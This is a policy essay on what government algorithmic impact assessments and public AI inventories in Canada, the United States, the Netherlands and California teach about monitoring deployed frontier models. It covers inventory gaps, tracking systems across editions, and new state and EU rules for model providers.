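# Lessons from government algorithmic impact assessments for monitoring deployed frontier models

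## Background: how governments came to oversee their own algorithms, and what a frontier model changes

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written examination of what an automated system could do to the people it affects and how the organisation behind it will handle those risks. The organisation normally completes it before putting the system into use. The practice took hold in government, where agencies use software to sort applications, flag possible fraud and recommend decisions on permits and benefits, and where the people affected cannot choose another provider. Since 2019, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands have required or urged public bodies to list such software, assess it before use and monitor it afterwards.

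Those arrangements for overseeing government software have had mixed success over several years, and the results bear on the newer problem of monitoring frontier models. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. A frontier model may serve millions of people in uses that nobody listed in advance, and lawmakers in Europe and several US states have begun to demand that its maker monitor it.

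### Four instruments, in the order a system meets them

A public body starts by recording the system in an inventory, or register, which is a structured and usually public list of the algorithms or AI systems it uses. The US federal inventory counts use cases, where a use case is one AI system used by one agency for one purpose. An immigration agency that used the same translation tool for staff newsletters and asylum interviews would have two use cases.

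Few systems need the full procedure, so the next step is to classify them by risk. US agencies single out high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. Canada has four impact levels. An agency's duties depend on the system's category, so reclassifying a system adds or removes work for the agency that runs it.

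The next step is the impact assessment. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a scored questionnaire, and the score sets the impact level, so Canadian departments classify and assess on the same form. The Dutch Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA, from its Dutch name) is an unscored, guided discussion in which the people responsible for a system work through questions about its purpose, its data and the rights it affects. American agencies write an assessment for each high-impact use case, and an official signs it to accept the remaining risk.

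An assessment made before launch is a forecast, so someone has to check later whether it was right. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about how a system behaves, how people use it and how it affects them after release. A waiver is a recorded decision to excuse a system from a required safeguard. An agency's chief AI officer, the senior official who answers for its use of AI, can grant one before or after release. A serious incident is harm that a model caused or nearly caused and that its provider must report under a law or code.

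### Where the instruments came from

The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published the best-known early proposal for algorithmic impact assessments in 2018. Under the proposal, which was modelled on environmental impact assessment, agencies would examine their own automated decision systems, tell the public about them before buying them, invite comments, and let outside researchers study the effects over time. Governments adopted self-examination more readily than study by outside researchers. In the current American rules, for instance, the "independent" reviewer of an assessment is someone within the agency who did not work on the system.

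Canada was the first national government to act. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and made the AIA compulsory for the departments it covers. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in September 2020. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required US federal agencies to inventory their AI use cases every year. The Dutch government opened a national Algorithm Register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for childcare benefit fraud.

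Dutch authorities have used computers in their decisions since the 1980s. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, cites three successive scans of AI in Dutch public services, which found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024.

### Who is in charge, and on what authority

In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the federal government, runs the system. Cabinet ministers issued the directive as executive policy and can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, along with older ones they have since modified significantly. It covers more than AI, including simple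 hand-written rules that replace or assist an official's judgment. Some bodies fall outside the directive because of how Parliament set them up. For example, the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and handles benefits, has no duty to complete an AIA because of its founding statute.

In the United States, the rules come from both statute and executive policy. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to issue guidance on AI. It later wrote the inventory of AI use cases into law with the Advancing American AI Act. Congress mostly left OMB to decide what agencies must do about risky systems. The current requirements are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an April 2025 memorandum from OMB's director. The Department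 of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to inventory their use cases, and the memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

Policy of this kind can change quickly. The 2025 memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration had issued only a year earlier. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two and found that the newer one keeps the core requirements that agencies assess, test, train staff and monitor. But it merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into the single high-impact category, drops the opt-out for affected people, and encourages consultation instead of requiring agencies to notify the public in plain language. Langevin also stresses that OMB only sets the policy. Each agency designs its own procedure for carrying it out, and some have far more staff and expertise for this than others. Citizens also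 cannot rely on the memorandum in court, because it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

The Netherlands has the weakest formal duties of the three, with no general statute governing how public authorities use algorithms. The reasoning, as Verboeket and van den Brink explain it, is that an authority may choose its own tools unless a law forbids them, and that rules should fit the sector, such as healthcare or social security. The Interior Ministry runs the Algorithm Register, but registration is still voluntary, although a duty to register has been promised. The Ministry of Justice and Security issued guidelines that authorities should follow or explain why they have not, and these recommend an assessment such as the IAMA. Two outside bodies provide oversight. The Court of Audit examines how ministries and agencies use AI and publishes its findings. The data protection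 authority coordinates the supervision of algorithms and enforces privacy law, which applies only where a system processes personal data.

Dutch courts have applied old principles of administrative law, above all the duty to give reasons, to automated decisions. An authority must therefore be able to show a citizen which data it used and how they led to the outcome. The Council of State, which advises the government and is also the highest general administrative court, has hinted that an authority without an impact assessment may find its decision harder to defend. This gives the voluntary assessment some legal weight, but only when someone challenges a decision in court.

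### A benefits office buys an assistant

All three systems developed around software with a fairly narrow job. A frontier model reaches a public agency through more steps, as the following case shows.

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI assistant to help its caseworkers get through files faster. The assistant runs on a frontier model from an AI company, which is called the provider because it develops the model and sells access to it. A software firm connects the model to a database of benefits rules, adds a chat window and sells the result as the assistant. The office is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work, and the caseworker who types questions is the user. The claimant whose file goes through the assistant has none of these roles and may never learn that the assistant exists, but suffers the consequences if it gets something wrong.

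Whether the office has to assess the assistant depends on what the caseworkers use it for. Under the Canadian guide, a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action is in scope, and so is software that summarises a client's information for an officer who decides on eligibility. A chatbot that directs clients to government websites is out of scope, as is a generative AI tool that summarises unclassified news articles for colleagues, but a single assistant could do all four tasks.

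The American test also depends on the decision. Under Vought's memorandum, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding claims to critical federal benefits, and a human check does not by itself remove that label. What counts as a "principal basis" is open to argument. An office could say that the assistant only tidies up the file and the caseworker decides, but a caseworker with sixty files may in practice decide from the assistant's summary.

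Suppose the office does assess the assistant. It knows its claimants and the law, but it did not train the model and cannot look inside it. The memorandum requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test by other means, such as sending queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting results back. Querying can reveal a good deal about how the assistant treats typical files, but not what data the model was trained on. The second method depends on the vendor running the test honestly.

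Canadian departments must redo the algorithmic impact assessment when someone upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, but not when retraining leaves those capabilities largely unchanged. If a department built the software itself, its engineers can tell which kind of change was made. A frontier model's provider releases new versions to all its customers at once, on its own schedule, and an office that wants to know whether the latest version handles disability claims differently will probably have to repeat its tests.

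Verboeket and van den Brink note that a Dutch authority remains responsible for following the rules even when it outsources the work to a private firm. So the office carries the legal duty while much of the technical knowledge sits with the provider, two contracts away. The usual remedy is to set requirements in the contract. Amsterdam has written model clauses for municipalities that buy algorithms, and OMB encourages agencies to consider terms on performance monitoring. But a small office may struggle to get such terms when the supplier at the end of the chain is one of the largest AI companies in the world.

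### The rules for frontier providers

Lawmakers have started to put duties directly on providers. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that providers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training content, and that those with the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025. California's SB 53, which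 the governor signed on 29 September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model, and frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act contains much the same duties but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, although as of December 2026 large developers can already register.

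New York's definitions show that these state laws are aimed at model developers. The text that the New York State Legislature adopted defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which the provider does. In the benefits example, the office is the deployer, but New York's law places no duty on it.

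New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rewrite as bringing the act into line with California's law. Illinois has since enacted a third such law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

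The federal government has challenged state AI laws and considered overriding them, but so far it has not undone any. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at challenging these laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections.

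In Europe, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 but left the Commission free to enforce the chapter on models. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. For sixteen months, then, the Commission can question the company that trained the model behind a benefits office's assistant, but the Act's main duties for the office itself do not yet apply. Raposo, a critic of the Act's burdens, thinks the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

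The new laws also guard against different harms than the older government oversight systems do. New York's law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An assistant that led caseworkers to refuse ten thousand valid claims would normally fall far outside that definition, but an AIA or an IAMA is supposed to catch that kind of harm. The EU rules come closer to covering it, because they include fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

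Frontier models differ from government algorithms in two ways that determine how far the government instruments can help. The first is that their uses are open-ended. An American impact assessment begins with the system's intended purpose, and Canada's directive applies only once a system has a part in an administrative decision, so in both countries somebody has to say what the software is for before the assessment can start. A frontier model's provider can publish a list of intended uses, as New York will require, but its customers keep finding others.

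The other difference is that a government tool belongs to a public agency, while a frontier model belongs to a private company. A named official at the agency signed off on the risk, and auditors, courts and elected politicians can ask the agency why it went ahead. Regulators can question the company about the risks covered by their statutes, and customers can enforce their contracts with it. But a claimant who loses a benefit because of its model has no contract with the company and usually doesn't know which company made the model.

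## Inventories: how agencies list their algorithms and what the lists miss

Government AI inventories are self-reported. In the United States, OMB sends agencies a questionnaire each round, with instructions on what to include. Each agency decides which of its tools count as AI use cases, answers the questions for each one and posts the results. OMB merges the posted files into one spreadsheet and publishes it on GitHub. The next edition replaces that spreadsheet as the current record.

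A government shutdown delayed the deadline for agencies to post their latest lists by eight weeks, to 28 January 2026, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. OMB published its merged file in mid-April, while agencies were still editing their own lists. Agencies had just reached a deadline for applying safeguards to their high-impact systems, and around that time several added detail to their lists or removed the high-impact label from systems.

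Agencies have a lot of room in deciding what to list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank report, draws on interviews with federal technologists and an analysis of the inventories. It found that some agencies had entered statistical programming languages such as R as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others had left them out. Some had listed the same tool separately for each office that used it. Research projects are mostly exempt unless they aim to produce an application for the agency's own use, so somebody has to judge what the research is for.

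### What the American totals count

The federal inventory had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Brookings puts the growth from 2024 to 2025 at 69%. Press reports often give a higher rate because they start from a lower 2024 total. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both reported a 105% rise from 1,757 entries. FedScoop reported that total, covering 37 agencies, when OMB first released the 2024 list in December of that year. By 23 January 2025, OMB's repository for the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* held 2,133 entries.

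Even 69% probably overstates how fast agencies took up AI, because some of them, most clearly NASA, changed what they reported. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, placed NASA among the two agencies with the most use cases in fiscal year 2022. NASA listed only 18 in 2024 and then 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump did not reflect a major change in the agency's actual use. NASA had started to include research and development projects after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its previous list. NASA alone accounted for more than a quarter of the 1,478 entries the government added that year.

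The total also includes many systems that are not in operation. Global Government Forum counted 1,818 entries for systems that agencies had deployed or were piloting, about half the list. Most of the rest were still in preparation, and agencies had retired about 9% of the systems listed. Five large agencies account for over half of the entries, according to Brookings, while the 11 small agencies on the list contributed 60 in total.

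GAO compared 20 agencies' inventories from an early round with the official instructions and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate. Some left out required items, such as whether a system was still in planning or already running. Two agencies had listed tools that they later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their lists, and in the follow-ups it published during 2024, it had not closed any of those recommendations. It found that newer lists from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs were still missing information.

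GAO could find these errors because it had lists to check. The Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency's officials could not determine why, and that they cited a lack of documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. By the time the agency published its list, it had paused almost all its use of AI for a year.

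According to Brookings, the inventory's 3,611 entries also leave out any AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that President Trump set up in early 2025 to cut waste and fraud with "modern technology". DOGE was probably the administration's most controversial technology project. Reporting was already incomplete before DOGE. Research by Lawrence, Cui and Ho in 2023 found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published the inventories they were required to publish.

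### Following one system from year to year

To monitor a system, an overseer has to be able to find it again in the next edition. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, tried to do this for the whole federal list. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over, with traces of the old text still legible.) The natural method would be to match identification numbers, but the three editions made that impossible:

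| Edition | Entries | Questions | Identification numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | One format across agencies |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | None in the merged file |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | Different formats; 704 entries without one |

The researchers had to match entries by name instead. Within each agency, they first linked entries whose titles were identical, or were long and began the same way, producing 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025. A program then gave every possible pair of the remaining entries a score between 0 and 1, based on the similarity of their titles (72% of the score), descriptions (20%), and office names (8%). An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. The first author read the 186 most promising pairs and accepted 170.

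That last step required judgement. The author accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51, as the same system, but rejected a match between Homeland Security's "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

Das and colleagues matched 1,332 pairs of entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, which left about 800 of the 2024 entries unmatched. The published files don't show whether agencies dropped those systems, merged them with others or renamed them. The researchers could follow only 150 systems through all three editions.

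They then compared the answers, but only where an agency had to answer the same question about a system in both years. Otherwise, changes in the form would have looked like changes in disclosure. For example, OMB had dropped a question about whether a risky system could act without direct human involvement, and agencies no longer had to answer several other questions about a system that moved out of the riskiest category. Agencies also reported commercial products, such as office chatbots, in a separate file.

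The answers improved in some respects. The share left blank on the question of who had developed a system fell from about one in five to under 3%. But on four questions that the researchers followed closely, two departments produced most of the change. The Department of Justice supplied 89% of the new answers in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, Justice left the question about personal information blank for every entry that required an answer, but in 2025 it left none blank. Veterans Affairs had answered that question for nearly all its entries in 2024, then left it blank for all 159 in 2025.

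Across the government, 102 of the linked systems gained an answer to that question and 90 lost one, so the net gain of 12 greatly understates how many entries changed. The pattern probably reflects how two departments handled a form more than anything they did to their systems.

The lost answers could be valuable. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results and medications, and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the factors the model used. Those fields are blank in the 2025 entry, although Das and colleagues found no sign that the system had changed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department might be taking as much care as before without publishing the details, but that the missing information left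 her with "a lot less confidence" that it was.

An agency's answer can also change from one year to the next without explanation. Each federal information system needs a security approval before it can run. When asked whether its AI systems had one, the Department of the Interior answered mostly yes in 2024 and mostly no in 2025, with 52 linked systems changing from yes to no. The department may have read the question differently the second time, since an approval may belong to a larger system that contains the AI, but the merged file doesn't have enough information to check this.

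Das and colleagues worked from public answers and did not observe the agencies, so they can show that a description disappeared but not whether the agency also dropped a safeguard. Their links also miss systems that agencies renamed beyond recognition. Neither limit much weakens the complaint about identifiers, since both would matter less if every system kept the same number permanently.

### California's second attempt

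California ran its inventory twice under the same law, so it is the best available test of what happens when a central office checks agencies' answers. A 2023 statute requires the California Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, buy or develop. These are systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions on housing, jobs, education or criminal justice. The state reported none in its first inventory.

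That was hard to believe, as the non-profit news outlet CalMatters pointed out when the first report appeared. Its article *California admits using high-risk AI* gives two of the reasons. The state's prisons had used a program called COMPAS for at least a decade to score inmates' risk of reoffending. The employment department had used fraud-detection software that paused benefits for 600,000 Californians between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

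The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* describes the second round. The department surveyed 182 agencies, and 175 answered. It excused the other seven, mostly because another agency's answer already covered them. Officials then met the agencies that had reported systems and asked whether each system's automated features were switched on and whether its output materially affected an actual person. They also asked whether staff acted on a simple result immediately or weighed a more complex one in a longer review.

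The finished inventory names eight systems at four agencies, six of them in use. Three belong to the prison and parole system: a risk score based on criminal records, a tool that recommends how to respond to parole violations and when to discharge someone from parole, and COMPAS. California State University uses one program to watch students during remote exams and another to detect AI-written essays. The employment department uses software to flag possible fraud in unemployment claims. The remaining two were a cannabis-packaging checker still in development and an abandoned university experiment with screening job applications.

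The questioning also led six agencies to withdraw seven entries after rechecking the legal definition. The transport department, for example, had reported two research tools that did not affect any individual, and a science museum had reported a product whose automated features it had turned off. The technology department agreed with all the withdrawals and published each agency's reasons.

CalMatters reported that the department attributed the higher count to its more thorough evaluation, including the meetings. That can only be part of the explanation, because the department said officials interviewed agencies that had already reported a system. The interviews could confirm or remove entries but could hardly have produced the first ones, so at least some agencies must have answered the survey differently from the year before. The prospect of an interview or the embarrassing press coverage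 may have made them more careful. The comparison is still good evidence that self-reporting alone can be badly inaccurate, since the law had not changed and COMPAS had been in use all along.

Agencies that left out a system, whether by oversight or by choice, also faced much less scrutiny than agencies that reported too much. About 165 agencies reported no high-risk systems. They could add one after the deadline, but the department describes no interviews with them.

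CalMatters found that the inventory also omits Poppy, an assistant for state employees that runs on models such as Anthropic's Claude, and the state university's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT. Several generative AI pilots are missing too, including one to help businesses file taxes. These omissions may well be lawful, because the statute covers systems that take part in certain decisions, and a general assistant isn't tied to any particular decision. The cannabis-packaging checker also uses OpenAI's technology, but it is listed because the regulator gave it a specific job.

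### Canada and the Netherlands

Canada published its first federal AI Register in November 2025. The government assembled it from existing records and called it a "minimum viable product", meaning a first version with just enough in it to be useful. This approach was quick, but the register would omit any system that wasn't in those records.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the Register. The researchers counted the systems by who used them, who had built them and what stage they had reached. They also coded the written descriptions, using a framework for studying public-sector algorithms that covers the organisation around a system and the judgement of its staff as well as the software. They recorded both what the entries emphasised and what they left out. The coding was interpretive, and the researchers did not measure agreement between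 coders.

About 86% of the systems in the Register are for government employees, and their descriptions emphasize saving time and reducing workloads. Departments were still developing 44% of the systems and had 39% in production. Microsoft was the largest outside supplier, with 46 systems. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Entries also rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results, even for sensitive systems. For instance, the border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system, but its entry gives almost no information about how officers review the flags.

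Only 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations appear in the Register, though some of the others may use no AI. A more telling absence is Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about Chinook for years, but the Register lists no system of that name, so applicants who have heard of it cannot look it up. Das and colleagues could not tell whether officials had left it out or described it differently.

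The researchers also found few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments among the entries, although Canadian departments must complete and publish one for each system the directive covers. The Register and the assessments should support each other, since a list of systems lets outsiders see which assessments are missing. Canada's second Register is due by the end of 2026, and Das and colleagues expect it to repeat the American problems unless it has permanent identifiers and a record of changed fields.

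Unlike the other countries, the Netherlands has an outside count to compare with its register. In a 2024 study of AI in central government, the Court of Audit found 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register, where registration was voluntary.

The Register passed its 1,000th entry in July 2025, but this total is not comparable with the earlier figure because the Register also accepts simple algorithms that are not AI and entries from local authorities. Another audit would be needed to show whether coverage has risen. Estimates of how many systems belong in a register also differ. The national scan that Verboeket and van den Brink cite found 266 AI applications across Dutch public services in 2024, far fewer than the auditors found in central government alone.

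The promised Dutch duty to register algorithms would give agencies one less excuse for the gaps, but someone would probably need to check compliance. American agencies have had such a duty for years, yet the Small Business Administration published nothing until 2026. The Dutch Court of Audit has already shown how to check compliance.

### What people could do with the lists

Despite their faults, the inventories provide information that would otherwise take a major research project to collect. In 2020, before the federal reporting duty began, a team led by David Engstrom had to conduct its own census of federal agencies and found 157 uses of AI at 64 of them. By 2026, anyone could download a file with more than twenty times as many entries.

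Auditors and journalists have made good use of these files. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) used inventory data to show that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses roughly doubled. The *Washington Post* analysed more than two dozen agency lists and found hundreds of projects launched in the previous year, many with central roles in law enforcement, immigration and health, according to an extract posted by beSpacific (2026). Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) uses individual entries to argue that agencies were handing sensitive functions to machines with too little transparency. FedScoop found two tools in the 2025 inventory that a health department office uses to search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

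An incomplete list can still be useful, because an entry that names a system and its purpose gives a reporter, a lawyer or an auditor something to ask about. Íñigo de Troya and co-authors, whose work Das and colleagues cite, started from algorithm registers and worked with other people to map the systems. They found problems, such as wrongful benefit denials, that were not recorded in the entries.

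Agencies can also learn from the lists. The Canadian government presented its Register partly as a way to avoid duplicated work. The entries show that several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, so a department that wants its own chatbot can see which others to contact.

### What a list of models could borrow

A public list of frontier models would be far shorter than a list of everything agencies do with AI, and it could easily avoid much of what went wrong with the government inventories. Each model needs a permanent identifier, and each significant version needs its own, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Das and colleagues cite work by Abraham and Bucknall on how providers update models after release without updating the documentation. If the version a regulator examined in March shares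 an entry with the one customers use in September, the regulator's findings may no longer apply, and nobody could tell from the list.

Inventories should also keep old answers visible, with dates. In the American inventory, an answer can disappear because OMB dropped the question, the agency moved the system to another category, someone left the field blank, or the system itself changed. The latest file looks the same in all four cases. Das and colleagues recommend a change log, an explanation whenever a system changes category, and separate codes for the different kinds of missing answer. German register platforms also discard earlier versions. For a frontier model, the history could show whether a provider had stopped reporting a particular test and what reason it gave.

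Someone also has to check the answers. California's technology department improved its list with only a survey, some meetings and a few pointed questions. An office in charge of a model list could go further by comparing what providers report with their product announcements, contracts and press coverage, and by commissioning an independent count like the Dutch one. Because few companies train frontier models, the office could question all of them, including any that claimed to have nothing to report.

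## Why a list of uses does not fit a general-purpose model

A government could keep an accurate list of frontier models because there are few of them, but listing what people do with those models is much harder. Each entry in the US inventory covers a single use case and, usually by implication, one group of affected people. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) ties each use case to a "specific scenario", and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) kept that wording.

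A score that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend fits that definition well. The prison service bought it for that purpose, runs it on a known group of people and can describe what staff do with the result. An assistant built on a frontier model can be used for whatever its users think of. Staff can use the same chat window to write a colleague's leaving card and to work on a disability claim, without any new purchase or approval.

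### What the United States did about office chatbots

In the 2024 inventory, agencies had to state in each entry whether the use was one of 19 common tasks for commercial AI, such as summarising a long report. Das and colleagues explain that uses relying only on a commercial AI product of this kind were exempt from many of the later questions. A reader could still see which office had the tool and what it was for.

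For 2025, OMB stopped requiring a separate report on every use of off-the-shelf AI, which it called "impracticable". The law did not let agencies leave such uses out, so OMB had each agency fill in one form certifying which of 20 listed tasks it used commercial AI for. The tasks range from sorting incoming email and writing code to unlocking a phone with the owner's face. If many offices do the same task, the agency can report it once.

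In the resulting file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. OMB did not ask the agencies what data staff gave Copilot or who checked its output. Das and colleagues conclude that the federal government no longer has an account of the individual uses of its most widespread AI.

Agencies reported more uses on the new form. The share that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025, and the shares for the other tasks on both lists also rose. Some of the increase is real growth, but the 2024 figure was probably too low, because ticking a box once is much easier than writing an entry for each use. OMB got a better idea of how many agencies use these tools, but it lost most of its information about how they use them.

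It also split the records for a single product between two files. GovExec counted 102 entries in the main 2025 inventory that involve a version of Copilot, and 25 that involve Anthropic's Claude. Those entries are not linked to the agency-level file, so an outsider cannot tell whether an agency that ticked "summarising" there was reporting an activity already listed in the main inventory.

OMB still requires agencies to write an individual entry for each high-impact use, even if the tool is an ordinary commercial product. This safeguard works only if someone notices when an ordinary task becomes a high-impact one. OMB's list includes "summarizing the key points of a lengthy report." A caseworker who has the assistant condense a claimant's medical file is doing something very similar, but the claimant's income may depend on that summary.

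### One office, one assistant, 1,000 staff

The number of entries depends heavily on what counts as one entry. For example, the benefits office described earlier might have 1,000 staff and one contract for the assistant. All figures here are illustrative.

Each employee sends the assistant 20 requests a day for 220 working days, which makes 4.4 million a year across the office. The requests fall into 12 kinds of task, such as drafting letters, translating and summarising files, and each of the office's eight teams does all 12. Some of the answers inform four kinds of decision about individuals: who qualifies for disability benefit, who must repay money, whom to refer for a fraud investigation, and which employees to promote.

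| What counts as one entry | Entries | What the entry can record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence | 1 | Supplier, start date, number of users | Every purpose |
| The task | 12, or 96 if each team reports separately | The kind of work | Whose file it is and what depends on the answer |
| The decision affected | 4 | Who is affected, who checks the answer, how to appeal | Uses that feed no decision |

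The licence entry takes almost no effort to maintain and stays accurate all year, even if caseworkers start pasting medical records into the assistant. An overseer can learn little from it beyond the fact that the office has an assistant.

Counting by task can raise the total from 12 to 96 without any change in what staff do. Brookings found that some federal agencies did list the same tool once for each office. A task entry also doesn't show how closely a person supervises the work. For example, "drafting documents" would cover any session that produces a blog post or article. Anthropic (2026) examined such sessions in the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models. In the chat product and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which people use mainly for programming,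 the median session contained a single human prompt.

The four decision entries hold most of what a claimant or a court would want to know, but decisions are hard to find. If the fraud team starts asking the assistant which landlords' claims look odd, and inspectors visit those landlords first, the licence count stays at one. The task count also stays at 12, because "analysing data" was already on the list. The decision count should rise to five, but it will rise only if a manager learns of the new practice and recognises it as a decision.

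### Listing the models instead

One alternative is to record the model and version each system runs on. OMB's 2025 form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model or version. If a software firm sells an assistant under its own brand, the entry may name only that firm.

This gap has already had practical consequences. GovExec reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had ordered agencies to drop their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official carrying out that order could search the inventory for entries that mention Claude, but a product that ran on Claude under another company's name would be much harder to find. A regulator who discovered a dangerous fault in one version of a model would have the same trouble finding the products that used it.

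A useful entry would also have to record how the model reaches the office. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish a model's provider from its host, which runs the model on its servers, and from application developers, such as the firm that sells the office its assistant. One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or different companies may fill them. For example, the French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts for other firms to build on. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and there may be no large host to ask.

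The EU's public database of high-risk AI systems has a similar gap. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, suppliers must enter each system's trade name, its intended purpose, and a short description of its inputs and operating logic. The database has no field for the general-purpose model a system is built on, although a supplier could mention it in the description.

Adding a model field to both forms would be easy, and it would let officials trace a fault from the model to the offices that depend on it. But the field would not show what those offices use the model for. All 4.4 million requests in the example would be recorded under the same model name, from leaving cards to disability claims.

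### Listing only decisions about people

A second option is to list only uses that inform decisions about individuals. California's inventory works this way, as does the American rule that high-impact uses need their own entries. This keeps the list short and lets each entry include enough detail to be useful.

Applying the approach to a general-purpose assistant, though, means assuming that staff use it only for minor work. The companies' data give some reason to doubt that. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decision-making was the largest category of work use of ChatGPT in the United States, at 21.6% of requests, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. In a pilot that Anthropic ran with outside researchers, a Stanford University lab found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the Claude conversations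 it studied. The lab had expected less delegation because earlier research suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves.

Neither figure applies directly to a benefits office. The ChatGPT data come from personal accounts, and the Stanford lab counted any work that affects others or is hard to undo, a far broader category than legal decisions. The lab also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. An agency could fairly cite that finding to argue that its caseworkers still make the decisions. But relying on staff to report the uses that matter is still risky, because the figures suggest that consequential use is routine, and people may not see it as special.

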